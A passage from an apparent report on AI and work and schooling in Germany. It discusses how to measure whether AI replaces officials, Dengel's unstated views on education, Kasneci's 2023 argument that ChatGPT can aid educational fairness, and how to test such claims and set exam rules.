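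Ordinary figures will show whether AI is assisting people or replacing them. If the number of decisions one official signs per day rises from 20 to 400 and the official almost never changes one, the program is doing the job, even if the job is still formally the official's. Managers can test this by adding known errors to the cases and counting how many the official catches. Comparing similar firms that use AI heavily and lightly can show its effect on employment, including whether the heavy users produce more with the same staff or the same amount with fewer, and whether they still hire beginners. Hiring beginners matters because they usually learn a profession on its simpler tasks, which firms can hand to AI first. If nobody learns on those tasks, fewer people will eventually be able to catch the program's mistakes.

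### Schools and universities

Dengel's position depends on people who can judge a machine's work, but he has not explained in any traceable statement how schools should educate them. No statement from him has surfaced on homework, examinations, what pupils should still learn to do unaided, or whether schools should ban ChatGPT or teach it. His closest remark, in the November 2025 interview, is that DFKI supports the training of AI specialists, who are a small part of the workforce. The centre in Kaiserslautern that acatech announced in 2023 was to offer some informal education through a showroom where the public could try out AI.

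Other German academics took a position early. On 6 February 2023, Technische Universität München published an interview with Enkelejda Kasneci titled *ChatGPT kann zu mehr Bildungsgerechtigkeit führen* ("ChatGPT can lead to more fairness in education"). She presented a paper by more than 20 researchers from Munich's two big universities. At a time of great uncertainty in schools, they argued that language models also offered many opportunities to help learners and ease teachers' workloads.

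Such claims are hard to test. Comparing pupils who use a chatbot with pupils who don't gives only weak evidence of the chatbot's effect, because the two groups differ from the start. KAS found that ChatGPT's users in Germany were younger than the population as a whole, more often male and rather better educated. If pupils who use a chatbot do better in examinations, the chatbot may not be the reason. A study can avoid this problem by randomly assigning similar pupils to work with or without AI, and then testing both groups without it.

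The same finding is a reason to doubt the promise of fairness. A free tutor helps poorer pupils catch up only if they use it at least as well as richer ones, and when use is voluntary, they seem to use it less well. Schools could partly correct this by giving every class access and showing pupils how to ask for an explanation or a practice question. A complete ban would prevent these uses as well as chatbot-written essays, while unrestricted use for homework would leave teachers unable to tell who had written it. A workable rule is probably somewhere in between. To find out what pupils can do alone, schools have to hold at least part of an examination without the chatbot.
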